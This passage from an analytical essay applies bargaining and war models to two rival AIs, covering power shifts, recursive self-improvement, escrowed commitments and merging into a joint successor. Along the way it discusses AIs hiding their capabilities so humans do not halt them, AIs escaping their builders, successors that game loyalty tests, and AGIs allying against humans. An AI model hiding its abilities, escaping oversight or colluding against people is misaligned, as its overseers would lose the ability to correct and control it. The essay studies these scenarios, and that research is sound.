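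When AIs like to gamble, a larger capability gap makes a settlement easier to reach. If A's chance of winning rises to 99 percent, A needs about 80 of the 100 units to settle and B needs 8, which leaves 12 to spare. War is not much of a gamble for A at those odds, and B has little to hope for from it. Two evenly matched AIs would each need about 57 units, which is more than the total available, so these AIs are more likely to fight when they are roughly equal.

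Powell's lottery for the undamaged prize would prevent war even with squared values, if someone could enforce it. Both AIs would prefer the lottery to war if A's chance of winning it were anywhere from 58 to 93 percent, so they could use the same odds as the war. For example, they could roll a ten-sided die, with B keeping the prize only on a ten.

But if B rolls a ten, A can attack anyway and still has a 90 percent chance of winning. B's chance of keeping the prize would fall from 10 percent to 1 percent, so B is better off fighting at the start. Paying B to surrender has the same flaw, because A can take the payment back once it is in control. The odds are common knowledge in this example, and the deal fails only because nobody can make A respect the result. A merger would avoid the problem by leaving no separate A to break the agreement.

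### Hidden strength

Two AIs that disagree about who would win may have no split that satisfies both. Let *p*_A be A's estimate of its own chance and *p*_B be B's estimate of A's chance. The range is empty if

*p*_A − *p*_B > *d* / (1 − *d*).

If war would destroy 20 percent of the prize, A's estimate of its chance of winning can exceed B's estimate of that chance by up to 25 percentage points before agreement becomes impossible. For example, if A puts its chance at 95 percent and B puts it at 65 percent, A demands at least 76 units of a 100-unit prize and B demands at least 28, for a total of 104. If war would destroy only 1 percent, a gap of just over one point is enough to prevent agreement. A very strong AI that could defeat a weak rival with little destruction may therefore fight because of a small disagreement about its chance of winning.

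Wrong estimates of A's chance of winning prevent a settlement only if the two AIs disagree. If both wrongly put that chance at 95 percent, they can still settle without either finding out that it was wrong.

War can also happen without overconfidence, when one side knows something the other doesn't. Suppose A is either strong, with a 90 percent chance of winning, or moderate, with a 60 percent chance. A knows which, but B thinks there is a 30 percent chance that A is strong. B can make one offer. To settle, a strong A needs at least 72 units and a moderate A needs at least 48.

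If B offers 72, A accepts whether it is strong or moderate, and B keeps 28. If B offers 48, B keeps 52 when A is moderate but gets a war worth 8 when A is strong, for an average of about 39. B therefore does better with the low offer, even though it leads to war three times in ten with a strong A that would have accepted 72. B switches to the higher offer only when it thinks A is at least 55 percent likely to be strong.

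A can't solve the problem just by announcing that it is strong, because a moderate A would make the same announcement to get 72 units instead of 48. Proving its strength may also hurt A. If A's strength lies in a secret way into B's systems, demonstrating it would show B what to repair.

Goldstein argues that such failures are especially likely between humans and AI, and several of his reasons apply equally to two AIs. They would fight with new kinds of weapons and have no earlier wars to learn from. Their training produces strategies that even their developers struggle to interpret, and they may behave unpredictably in situations unlike their training. Other reasons depend on one side being human. Goldstein expects people to misjudge how attacks developed against bodies would work against machines, and to assume that AIs will always be docile, which amounts to putting the chance of human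 victory at 100 percent.

Goldstein also expects humans and AIs to analyze evidence differently and reach different forecasts. Two AIs that learned from similar data by similar methods seem less likely to disagree in this way, though they still could if their designs differed greatly. He recommends better tests of capability, war games, and AIs that reason in familiar ways. For two AIs, each of these would help mainly by making their estimates more similar.

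An AI may also want to look weaker than it is. In one of Mohseni's results, highly capable AIs all hide their ability, whatever their goals, if humans would halt any AI they recognized as highly capable, such AIs are not too common, and the AIs expect to lose less by hiding than they would gain by continuing. A weaker AI that expected to overtake a suspicious rival would have the same reason to hide its ability, but it would want to look strong when negotiating over its share. A rival that seems weak could therefore be weak or be hiding its ability until it can overtake the stronger AI, so the stronger AI cannot assume that waiting would help it.

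### Power shifts and preventive war

Even when neither side has secrets, a stronger AI may attack because it expects to become weaker. Suppose A and B compete for 100 units now and another 100 later. If they fight now, the winner gets both, but the war destroys 20 percent of each. A has a 70 percent chance of winning now, but B is improving so quickly that A's chance will later be 5 percent.

War now is worth 0.7 × 160 = 112 to A. B can offer at most 100 units today. In the second period, A can count only on the value of going to war then, which is 0.05 × 80 = 4. A can therefore count on at most 104 from peace, which is less than 112, so it attacks.

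Peace would leave 200 units, 40 more than war. Both sides would gain if A got 120 and B got 80, since B can expect only 48 from the war. But A would have to receive at least 20 of its 120 units in the second period, and by then B would have no reason to hand over more than 4. Mohseni finds the same pattern when humans decide whether to stop an AI from becoming independent of them. Stopping it can leave both sides worse off, and a binding promise about later shares would prevent that loss.

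Small changes in the numbers can bring peace back.

| A's chance now | A's chance later | Value to A of war now | All of today's prize plus A's later war value | Can B buy peace? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5% | 112 | 104 | No |
| 70% | 15% | 112 | 112 | Borderline |
| 70% | 30% | 112 | 124 | Yes |
| 60% | 5% | 96 | 104 | Yes |

The table assumes that B keeps all 20 units saved by avoiding a war in the second period. If A and B shared those units instead, A would get 14 units in that period and 114 in total, slightly more than it could expect from attacking.

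With only two periods, B can always buy off a side that is already behind, because one period's prize is large compared with what that side could win. But over ten periods, with the same drop in A's chance of winning to 5 percent after the first, the most A can get from peace is 136, made up of 100 today and 4 in each of the nine later periods. War now is worth 800 multiplied by A's chance of winning, so A would attack with any chance above 17 percent. A rising leader would then have to worry about desperate attacks from much weaker AIs.

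Goldstein expects dangerous power shifts between humans and AI because AIs improve with more data and computing power, sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and may speed up their own development. Two rival AIs could both improve in these ways, and if they did so at the same rate, their relative strength might not change. The danger comes from one improving faster than the other. Sudden jumps are the most troubling because, as Goldstein reports from Fearon's work, rational sides may be able to bargain their way through a gradual shift, where each step is small enough for the rising side to compensate the declining one.

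Sometimes the deal itself would shift power. Goldstein's examples are agreements about whether an AI may improve itself or must accept an off switch. Two AIs would face this problem with almost any division of computing power, since the chips one side gives up could later be used against it. A shift in power can also favor peace. If B gave A chips and accepted a slower rise, A might not decline as far and would have less reason to attack.

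Goldstein still worries that a war, once started, might have no natural limits. He compares the choice between limited and total war to a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same.

Humans have used coastlines, borders and the distinction between soldiers and civilians as obvious stopping points in war, but Goldstein doubts that these would mean much to an AI. Two AIs might more easily recognize limits that applied equally to both, such as leaving each other's power stations alone. Such limits would no longer apply equally if one AI ran in a few large data centers and the other was spread across thousands of rented machines.

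A war without limits does more damage once it starts, but the lack of limits can also make war less likely. If both sides expect total war, they expect a larger *d*, which leaves more room for a settlement. The worst case is when the leader expects a limited war with a small *d* and then can't keep it limited.

### How peace can leave the weaker side worse off

The weaker AI can do badly even if it avoids war. Mohseni distinguishes a side's disagreement point, which is what it would get if bargaining failed, from what it would have if the two sides had never met. Bargaining guarantees only that a side does at least as well as its disagreement point.

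Suppose B is running its projects alone with 40 units of computing power. A then arrives and could leave B with 10 units by outbidding it for electricity or seizing most of its chips. If A has nearly all the bargaining power, it offers B about 11 units, and B accepts. Both do better than they would without a deal. In Mohseni's terms, the settlement is peaceful and efficient, but it leaves B worse off than before contact, with almost three quarters of its computing power lost.

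How much B can get from an AI that doesn't care about it depends on how much A relies on what B supplies and how much damage B could do if they failed to agree. Both are measured as fractions of what A could produce with all the resources. In Mohseni's model, the sum of these fractions is the largest share of the resources A would give away. If A would lose 10 percent of its output without B's help, and B could destroy another 5 percent, A would give B at most 15 percent of the resources. If B needed 20 percent to be as well off as before, no deal would be acceptable to both.

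This part of the argument applies well to two AIs, because it concerns what each side can supply or destroy. Growth can weaken both kinds of leverage. If A's output rises tenfold and B's ability to do damage stays the same, the damage B can do falls from 5 percent of A's output to half a percent. A's dependence on B could also end sooner than an AI's dependence on human workers, because B probably offers fewer services that A can't copy than human workers do at first.

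Mohseni finds that as AI grows more capable, it must become almost perfectly aligned with human interests to protect people. This finding is harder to apply to two AIs because it assumes that AI's use for extra resources grows without bound relative to what those resources are worth to humans. A weaker AI might have open-ended goals of its own and gain just as much from extra resources. The model's starting point is also less clear for two AIs, which may develop side by side with no period before contact.

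A weaker AI can improve its disagreement point, which is what it would get without a deal, by preparing to resist. *Bargaining versus Fighting* (Skaperdas, 2006) treats arms and legal spending as costly efforts that change each side's disagreement point, and therefore what they can agree on. The weaker AI may get a larger share by arming, but both sides then have less to divide.

### The case for compromise

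Mohseni cites the opposite view from Matthew Barnett, a writer on the economics of AI, who argues that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. Satisfying people who mainly want to consume would take few resources, and an AI with a limited goal would gain little by taking what they have. The argument would apply equally to a weak AI with modest needs.

Defenders of compromise add that conquest is risky and that a highly capable AI can get rich by trading. A plan to seize power may leak, especially if it needs allies. Strong AIs may also want to protect weaker AIs' property because they expect newer systems to overtake them one day and don't want to set a precedent for taking property from obsolete AIs.

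That last reason applies only in a population of AIs that will remember how each one behaved. If there are only two, a leader that expects to stay ahead has no successor to fear. Whether a weak rival can be satisfied with few resources also depends on timing. If A's resources double every year and it leaves 5 of the first 100 units to B, A will always have 5 percent less than it would have had with all 100.

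The loss looks smaller when measured in time, because A reaches every later level of resources only 27 days later than it would have with all 100 units. If conquering B would delay A's growth by more than 27 days, A does better to settle, even if its ambitions are unlimited, unless policing B causes further delays. Barnett's case is therefore strongest when the weaker side needs little and can prolong a war.

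### Credible restraint by the leader

A rival that expects to lose its position may attack unless the future leader can promise not to crush it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could make such a promise if other countries feared that powerful AI would let the United States threaten their survival. The analysis concerns governments, but two AIs would face similar incentives.

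Spending money to show good intentions doesn't work well. A leader that plans to attack later has even more to gain from avoiding a war now than a peaceful leader does, so it would match whatever the peaceful leader spent. To reassure a rival, a leader has to accept a penalty that applies only if it breaks its word. Damage to its reputation can serve as that penalty to some extent, but a leader that no longer needs anyone's cooperation may not care about its reputation.

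Patell and Guest see more promise in escrow, where a third party holds something valuable that the leader forfeits if it attacks. A leader could keep many of its chips in a place it doesn't control and use them remotely, and the host could destroy them if the leader attacked. Because the leader would never need to withdraw the chips, it couldn't wait to get them back before attacking. But a deposit that looks large today may be trivial to an AI with a hundred times the resources. A leader strong enough to defeat its rival might also recapture the chips, though it would have to attack in two places at once.

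A more ambitious option is to make the attack impossible, for example by building AIs that always refuse to help with it. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. The rival would have to verify that the AIs really refuse, that no hidden AIs exist and that the next generation will refuse too. Intentions can also change after a promise is made. Patell and Guest worry that new leaders might take over or that power might corrupt the current ones, and an AI could similarly be retrained or modified.

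An imperfect promise may be enough to prevent war. In the two-period example, A attacks because war is worth 112 and peace at most 104. B could prevent the war by guaranteeing A just over 12 units in the second period instead of 4. A would also prefer peace if it thought there was an 18 percent chance that B would share the second prize equally and otherwise expected only 4 units, because peace would then be worth slightly more than 112. Patell and Guest make the same point about countries, which may doubt both that overwhelming superiority is possible and that the United States would abuse it. Partial reassurance could then be enough to keep them from attacking.

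### Alliances of weaker AIs

Several weaker AIs could also make war less attractive to the leader by fighting together. Suppose the leader has a strength of 100, four rivals have 30 each, and decisiveness is *m* = 2. The leader has a 92 percent chance of beating any one rival and, if it loses no strength along the way, a 71 percent chance of beating all four in separate wars. If the four fight together, its chance of winning is 41 percent.

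Alliances also matter for trade. Mohseni shows that if a powerful AI can buy the same input from several identical suppliers, competition pushes each supplier down to what it would get without a deal, however badly the AI needs the input. Suppose a service is worth 15 units to the leader and any of four weaker AIs can provide it. If they bargain separately, they undercut one another until the leader pays almost nothing, whereas an alliance of all four could hold out for up to 15 units. This only works if they control a chokepoint, meaning the leader can't get the service elsewhere or learn to do without it.

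Members of an alliance also have a commitment problem, and Garfinkel and Skaperdas list commitments within alliances among the central subjects of research on conflict. The leader can offer one member a separate peace. If one of the four accepts, the leader's chance against the other three rises from 41 to 55 percent, so it could offer generous terms. Defecting is risky, since the defector may later face a leader that has absorbed its former allies. If the alliance wins, its members still have to divide the prize, and they are no more able to enforce the division than they were before.

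## Arguments about how self-modification changes relative strength

A contest function gives the chance of winning based on each side's strength at the time of a fight, but two AIs' strengths may change after they meet. Each could take over more computing power, run more copies of itself, learn its rival's methods or redesign itself for conflict. New copies need chips, and data centers take a long time to build, but a better design can improve every running copy at once. The fastest large changes would therefore probably come from inventing or stealing a better design.

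### A race that starts at first contact

Suppose A starts with a strength of 2 that doubles every 20 days, while B starts with a strength of 1 that doubles every 10 days. The table uses the ratio formula with *m* = 2.

| Day | A's strength | B's strength | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 80% |
| 10 | 2.8 | 2 | 67% |
| 20 | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| 30 | 5.7 | 8 | 33% |
| 40 | 8 | 16 | 20% |

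A grows stronger every day, but B grows faster, so A's odds of winning halve every 10 days. If A is going to fight, it should fight soon. Preparing for war is worthwhile only if it strengthens A quickly enough. B's strength relative to A's rises 41 percent in 10 days, so spending 10 days on weapons helps A only if it makes A at least 41 percent stronger than ordinary growth would have.

The race also undermines any fixed settlement. If war would destroy 20 of 100 units, both sides prefer peace on day 0 if A gets between 64 and 84 units. On day 20, the range is 40 to 60, so no single split works on both days. Even if A accepts its minimum of 64 at the start, after about 17 days B would rather fight than let A keep that much. An agreement that reduces A's share as B grows could keep the peace, unless the power shift is so large that A prefers war now.

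The time until the two are equal is

log₂(A's initial strength / B's initial strength) / (1 / B's doubling time − 1 / A's doubling time).

If B doubled every 18 days instead of every 10, it would need 180 days to catch up instead of 20. A would have months to negotiate, but it would first have to estimate B's growth rate, which B has reasons to hide.

If the growth rates were reversed, A would gain by waiting, because its chance of winning would rise to 94 percent by day 20 and 98 percent by day 40. B would instead have a reason to hurry, since its chance would fall from 20 percent on day 0 to 6 percent by day 20.

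### Why a lead might widen

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine far better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. It could build a better machine, which could build a better one still, and he thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Researchers now call this process recursive self-improvement. If he was right, the stronger of two AIs would probably widen its lead, because it would be better at improving itself.

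Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that the explosion does not have to follow. It depends on how much larger each day's improvement becomes when an AI's algorithms are already 1 percent more efficient. If the daily improvement is also 1 percent larger, efficiency keeps doubling at a steady rate. If it is more than 1 percent larger, growth speeds up by itself. If it is less than 1 percent larger, because good ideas become harder to find, growth slows unless people or chips are added.

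Their model does not include two competing AIs, but the same rule can describe a gap between them. Suppose A starts twice as strong as B, both have the same inputs, neither learns from the other, and each one's fighting strength rises in proportion to the efficiency of its algorithms. The table compares them when B's strength has grown from 1 to 4.

| Extra daily improvement when an AI is 1% better | A's strength | A's chance of winning (*m* = 2) |
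|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.8 | 68% |
| 1% | 8 | 80% |
| 1.5% | 23 | 97% |

Self-improvement widens the lead only in the last row. In the first, both AIs improve themselves and the leader's advantage still fades.

An AI might not know whether self-improvement had passed the point where it becomes explosive. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a similar threshold and finds that a system can cross it before any acceleration becomes visible, and that rapid progress can also happen below it. A leader could therefore mistake a rival's temporary gains for the start of an explosion and attack unnecessarily.

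Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, argue that self-improving AIs would also improve their ability to wage war. Any AI that wants to survive for a long time, or whose goals cover the whole planet, has a reason to become capable of defeating its rivals, even if it wants to benefit people. Two such AIs might arm against each other because neither could be sure the other had stated its real goals.

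This argument gives both AIs a reason to arm, so it does not show that the leader would gain more from arming. Turchin and Denkenberger's better argument for a widening gap is about whether an AI cooperates with its owners. An AI that rebels has to escape, which is easier if it is small and agile, but improving itself takes a large program and uninterrupted time. An AI that works with its owners avoids this conflict and has fewer enemies. Turchin and Denkenberger therefore expect AIs with military backing to get ahead early, which could favor B if A is more skilled but has to hide from its builders.

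### Why a rival might catch up

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and the economist Robin Hanson debated in 2008 whether one AI could get far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky thought an AI able to rewrite itself might do so quickly, using insights about its own design that nobody else had. Hanson expected progress to come from many smaller improvements, made by different groups that would sell, copy and leak them. He thought no single project would get far ahead.

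Their disagreement is largely about how much of an AI's improvement comes from outside it. Hostility would weaken Hanson's argument, since two AIs preparing for war would stop trading their best methods, though either could still steal the other's.

Copying alone can let B catch up with A but not overtake it. If B only learned what A already knew, and their hardware were equal, A's chance of winning would fall towards 50 percent but no lower. A would have less reason to strike than in the example above, and might do better to guard its designs than to fight. To overtake A, B would need an advantage of its own, which Turchin and Denkenberger suggest a latecomer could get by learning from the first AI's failures or by combining stolen knowledge with a design that improves faster.

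Turchin and Denkenberger also doubt that the first AI's lead would be large. If 1,000 teams succeeded at random times over a year, the first two AIs would appear only eight or nine hours apart on average, although they concede that most teams aren't trying to build general AI. If strength doubled every 10 days, a nine-hour lead would make the first AI about 3 percent stronger and give it a 51 percent chance of winning at *m* = 2. A team that heard of a rival's success might also start its own AI's self-improvement early, whether or not it was ready.

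Public test results partly support Hanson's side. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows a gap of 22 points between the first and fourth companies on a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers, which means the first would win about 53 percent of votes against the fourth. But the lead of the best models with private weights over the best freely downloadable ones grew from 0.5 percent in August 2024 to 3.3 percent in March 2026. Votes on answers are also weak evidence about power in a conflict, and the leaderboard leaves out models that companies use only internally.

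Leaders can try to slow the spread of their methods. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes safeguards that make Claude less useful for building competing frontier models. At first, users could not see when these safeguards were active. According to the list of changes in *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic later switched to a safeguard that sends such requests to a different model.

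Diminishing returns could help a follower even without copying. Cunningham and colleagues list shortages of human labor, data and computing power for experiments as possible bottlenecks. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

The same bottlenecks can stop a follower's growth. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" when AI improves only one part of a process. For instance, software that already uses its chips at 50 percent efficiency can at most double its efficiency. If B's rapid growth in the day-20 example came from this kind of improvement, B would reach a strength of 2 on day 10 and stay there. A's chance of winning would dip to 67 percent but return to 80 percent by day 20, so an early attack would have been a mistake.

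### An AI that can't control its successor

An AI that redesigns itself for war could put itself in danger. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, Gans (2018) considers Bostrom's example of an AI that wants only to make paperclips and takes over the world to get more material, and asks how such an AI would become strong enough to do that.

His model has one AI and a population of people ranked by strength. A stronger agent can take everything from a weaker one without using up resources in a fight, so an AI that is stronger than everyone and has a use for every resource takes them all. But the AI starts with no strength and must spend resources to gain some. If each increase in strength brings in more resources than it uses, the AI keeps getting stronger until nobody can resist it.

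Gans then makes two assumptions:

- An AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialized goals.
- Gaining power requires an AI that specializes in gaining power.

To make itself stronger, the paperclip AI would have to create a successor that had a different goal, wanted its maker's resources and was stronger than its maker. People would lose control of an AI under the same conditions. The successor would take the paperclip AI's resources, leaving it unable to make any paperclips. Because the paperclip AI foresees this, it would never switch the successor on. It would still create AIs for research, since they have no power to take anything, and it would trade for what it needs.

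Ordering the successor to hand over whatever it seizes may not solve the problem. Gans argues that the successor could never be certain its job was finished. Since it might not be switched on again, it would keep running and gathering power in case its maker still needed it.

The first assumption is probably too strong, because an AI can rent more chips or repair its weaknesses without creating an agent that has different goals. Turchin and Denkenberger note that it could also edit its own code as it runs, although they expect it to avoid changing its core this way, which would limit its gains. To make deeper changes, it would have to build and test a copy, which might resist being switched off if it failed. Gans's argument therefore applies best to large redesigns.

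His model also has no rival AI, and adding one can change the answer. Suppose A can get 60 units from a settlement. A successor designed for war would certainly defeat B and leave 80 units, but A gains from the victory only if the successor keeps A's goals. A should create the successor only if the chance that it keeps those goals is above 75 percent. If A thinks B is about to build a warlike successor, which would leave A with 10 units, a chance above 12.5 percent is enough. Fear of each other could therefore lead both AIs to take a risk they would otherwise avoid.

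The argument fails if A can reliably verify that its successor shares its goals, because whatever the successor wins then serves A's purposes. Gans accepts that the takeover becomes possible again if an AI can commit its improved self to its original goals, but he leaves open whether it can.

Imperfect verification might be enough. Suppose half of the successors A could build would betray it, and a test catches 90 percent of those while passing all the loyal ones. A successor that passes is 91 percent likely to be loyal, well above the 75 percent A needs. But a successor smarter than A might recognize the test and behave well until it is over, so A may not know how good its test is.

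Being able to check a successor would be a source of strength. If B could do this and A couldn't, B could redesign itself safely while A had to risk an unsafe redesign or stay as it was, even if A was more capable when they met. Turchin and Denkenberger expect every self-improving AI to want a theory of how to control its successors. If people had already worked one out, both AIs might have it, in which case neither would have Gans's reason to avoid redesigning itself.

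### How fast AI is improving AI now

Existing systems can modify themselves in limited ways. The Chinese survey *递归自我改进* ("Recursive Self-Improvement", Huxiu, 2026) describes systems that rewrite the tools, memory and procedures around a language model without changing the model. One of them, ELITE, raised its score on a programming benchmark from 60.0 to 85.6 percent.

There is less evidence that models can successfully edit their own weights, the numbers set during training. In one experiment, a model with 27 billion weights gained 6.6 percentage points on mathematics problems it had not seen, but smaller models gained nothing or got worse. Huxiu also reports that checking the changes accounted for 75 to 94 percent of the cost of self-improvement in one analysis, so verification can be a burden even when nobody suspects the new version of disloyalty.

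Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Anthropic did not rate any of the work as fully autonomous. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that the company based these self-reported ratings on internal records, including Slack messages. The ratings do not measure how much faster the work gets done.

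Anthropic's own assessments of how much AI was speeding up its research were more cautious that summer. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judged the model "not close to substituting" for its researchers and engineers. Its August risk report described research as significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). A few months later, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share offering that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*.

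*Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* by Rodriguez reports a November estimate by METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI systems, based on 11 weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data. METR concluded that, as of October, Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier on tasks that are easy to measure, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI.

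The public can't fully check this estimate because the data came from Anthropic, which redacted most of the evidence that METR found most convincing. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic also commissioned the report, which appeared shortly before the planned share offering. Hyperdimensional reports that some skeptics attribute the company's progress to its rapidly growing spending on computing power. METR considered and rejected that explanation for the speed-up.

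In the day-20 example, B improves twice as fast as A. If their doubling times were 12 and 6 months instead of 20 and 10 days, B would catch up in a year. But METR compared Anthropic with its own past, and a rival might have sped up just as much.

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate whether the feedback is strong enough for growth to speed up by itself. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and calculate that this would require each extra point to raise research productivity by 15 percent. Claude gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, or roughly 9 percent per point. At 15 percent per point, they would have become more than nine times as productive.

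The 9 percent figure is based on a self-reported figure that Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. They also warn that the return per point has been rising and could soon cross the threshold. While the return is below the threshold, a head start alone tends to fade, and the AI with more chips, data and other inputs would eventually move ahead. Cunningham and colleagues expect that even small differences in skill between developers could become large differences in power once the return is above it.

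## Arguments about merging and binding agreements

An AI that can tell whether a new version of itself keeps its goals could probably also tell whether a new AI serves two sets of goals at once. Two rivals with this ability could merge instead of going to war or dividing resources and guarding their shares. They would replace themselves with one successor that pursues a weighted combination of their goals. The successor would have no rival to arm against, and neither original would survive to break the deal.

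### Trade or merge

The computer engineer Wei Dai reached this idea by comparing AIs with companies. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) pointed out that two companies that want to cooperate can either trade or merge. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems, but the larger company has more ongoing trouble getting its managers and staff to act in the owners' interests. A joint AI would have the goals its makers gave it, so they would have to check it only once, during construction. Dai suggested that any society of AIs might therefore merge voluntarily into one.

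A merger can make peace possible when guarding a split of the resources would use up more than war would destroy. If war destroys 20 of 100 units and a merger uses up only 5, the merger leaves 95. If A had a 90 percent chance of winning the war, both sides would prefer a merger that gave A's goals between 72 and 87 units.

Dai also considered minds that can't hand everything to a new AI but can rewrite their own goals. A group of them could adopt a combined goal, with a trusted third party checking that everyone had done it. Dai thought this merging might stop once only two groups remained, because nobody would be left to act as the third party. Two rival AIs would be in that position from the start, so building a new AI together looks more likely to work for them than agreeing to rewrite their own goals.

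Dai (2019), in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, argued that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it could not merge with one that doesn't. A strong AI that wanted to settle might therefore be unable to merge if its developers had kept an off switch.

*Self-modification as a game theory problem* (cousin_it, 2017) connects merging with the problem of redesigning oneself. An AI has to predict whether something as complex as itself will serve its goals, both when it deals with a rival and when it switches on a successor. If these two problems are the same, a solution to one also solves the other. An AI that could not trust its own redesigned successor, as in Gans's model, would have the same trouble trusting a successor it built jointly with a rival.

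The mathematics for this covers only toy cases so far. *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* describes a program that accepts a successor if the successor can't lose in fewer steps than the program itself. It accepts modified versions of itself, as well as any program that a standard system of arithmetic can prove will win. Real AIs rarely have goals as clear as not losing a game.

### A merger in four steps

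The discussion under cousin_it's post includes a simple plan for a merger:

1. The two AIs bargain over the design of a joint AI.
2. They build it in a place that both can monitor.
3. They gradually transfer all their resources to it.
4. Both originals shut down.

The plan relies on a process in which any cheating helps the other side, so neither AI has to prove that it is honest. One participant objected that a simultaneous shutdown invites cheating, since an AI that stayed on would gain an advantage. The gradual transfer in the third step is meant to address this objection, because by the end the joint AI holds nearly everything.

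The appendix to *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that Kokotajlo helped write, explains why cheating partway through is risky. If one side attacks when the replacement is 30 percent complete, it has to fight the 30 percent of its own infrastructure that already runs the new AI, as well as everything its opponent has.

The table gives an example in which A starts three times as strong as B, decisiveness is *m* = 2, and war destroys 20 of 100 units. Both sides hand over resources at the same rate, and the joint AI fights whoever breaks the deal.

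| Share handed over | A's remaining strength | Strength against A | A's chance of winning | Value of attacking to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 1 | 90% | 72 |
| 10% | 2.7 | 1.3 | 81% | 65 |
| 30% | 2.1 | 1.9 | 55% | 44 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 2.5 | 26% | 21 |

If A's goals are due 82 units under the merger terms, attacking is never worthwhile, and it becomes less attractive with each transfer. B's chances also fall, from 10 percent at the start to 4 percent once 30 percent has been transferred.

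The figures in the table apply only if the joint AI is loyal to the deal. If A has hidden a flaw in the joint AI that lets A take control, each transfer strengthens A instead. A's chance of winning would rise to 96 percent after 30 percent of the transfer and 98 percent after half. Gradual transfer therefore makes hidden sabotage more rewarding, even though it protects against open cheating.

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* acknowledges that each AI might try to sabotage the successor they build together. It answers that people manage to agree on international treaties, and that cryptography might let the AIs approve the successor only if it has the promised values. The comparison with treaties is weak when one AI is much more capable, because the weaker AI may not understand the successor's design, whereas governments can read what they sign. The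 weaker AI could insist on a design simple enough for it to check, though the successor might then perform worse.

### How strength sets the weights

The stronger AI will want its goal to count for more in the successor. *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) gives an example of why this can be complicated. One AI wants paperclips and the other wants staples. Each gets a value of 1 if at least 60 percent of the accessible universe becomes its favorite item, and 0 otherwise. Only one can succeed, and an even split would satisfy neither.

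A successor that added up the two AIs' values with fixed weights would pursue only the goal with the higher product of weight and chance of success. The AI whose goal would be dropped would foresee this and refuse to merge. A lottery to choose which goal the successor pursues could satisfy both. Suppose A has a 90 percent chance of winning a war, but the war has a 20 percent chance of leaving the winner too little to reach its goal. War then gives A a 72 percent chance of success and B an 8 percent chance. Both would do better with a lottery that gave A's goal a chance between 72 and 92 percent, and A's odds would rise with its strength.

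Standard decision theory never ranks a lottery above both of its possible outcomes. Dai concluded that two rational AIs might agree to merge only into an AI that is irrational by this standard. They could instead draw the weights at random and build a successor that uses the result. They would have to hand over their resources before the draw, because otherwise the loser could still attack, as with the ten-sided die.

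Fixed weights work better when each extra unit matters less than the one before. Suppose both AIs value a share of *x* units at √*x* and the successor maximises the weighted sum. The ratio of their shares is then the square of the ratio of their weights, so a weight of 75 percent on A's goal gives A 90 of the 100 units. The table shows which weights both sides would prefer to a war that destroys 20 units.

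| A's chance of winning | Shares for A that both prefer to war | Weight on A's goal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 to 80 | 33% to 67% |
| 70% | 39 to 93 | 45% to 78% |
| 90% | 65 to 99 | 58% to 92% |

B's ability to do damage also affects the weights. A commenter on cousin_it's post proposed that if a stronger AI could win a war that destroyed some amount of resources, it should merge and spend half that amount on the weaker AI's goal. If the war would destroy 20 units, B's goal would get 10. Another commenter objected that this rewards B for building weapons that make war more destructive, which could start an arms race. The reply was that B needn't build them, because the bargain would already take into account what B could do. That argument works only if A believes B could finish the weapons before A stopped it.

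### Different beliefs about the world

Two AIs with different beliefs may refuse to merge even when their goals are compatible. In another of Dai's examples, two AIs find a safe with a combination lock. Trying a combination costs a dollar, which is worth 2 units of utility to each AI, and the contents are worth 3. Each AI is 90 percent sure of a different combination. If they stay separate, each will try its own combination, because the expected value of 2.7 is more than the dollar is worth. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45 percent chance, for an expected value of 1.35, and would try neither, so both AIs would rather stay separate.

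In 2017 the AI researcher Andrew Critch worked out what a joint AI should do instead. If its makers disagree about the world, a successor that neither would want to change at the other's expense has to shift weight over time towards whichever maker predicted events better. Each side's new weight is proportional to

original weight × the probability that side gave to what then happened.

Suppose A starts with a weight of 60 percent and B with 40 percent. A thinks a new reactor design has a 90 percent chance of working, while B thinks it has a 30 percent chance. If it works, A's weight rises to 82 percent, and if it fails, A's weight falls to 18 percent. Both like this arrangement beforehand because, by their own estimates, A can expect an average weight of 75 percent and B can expect 63 percent.

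The two averages add up to more than 100 percent because each side expects to win what amounts to a bet. Critch's rule requires the successor to know each side's original beliefs, and the side that loses the bet must be unable to withdraw.

### Faked code and goals that nobody can find

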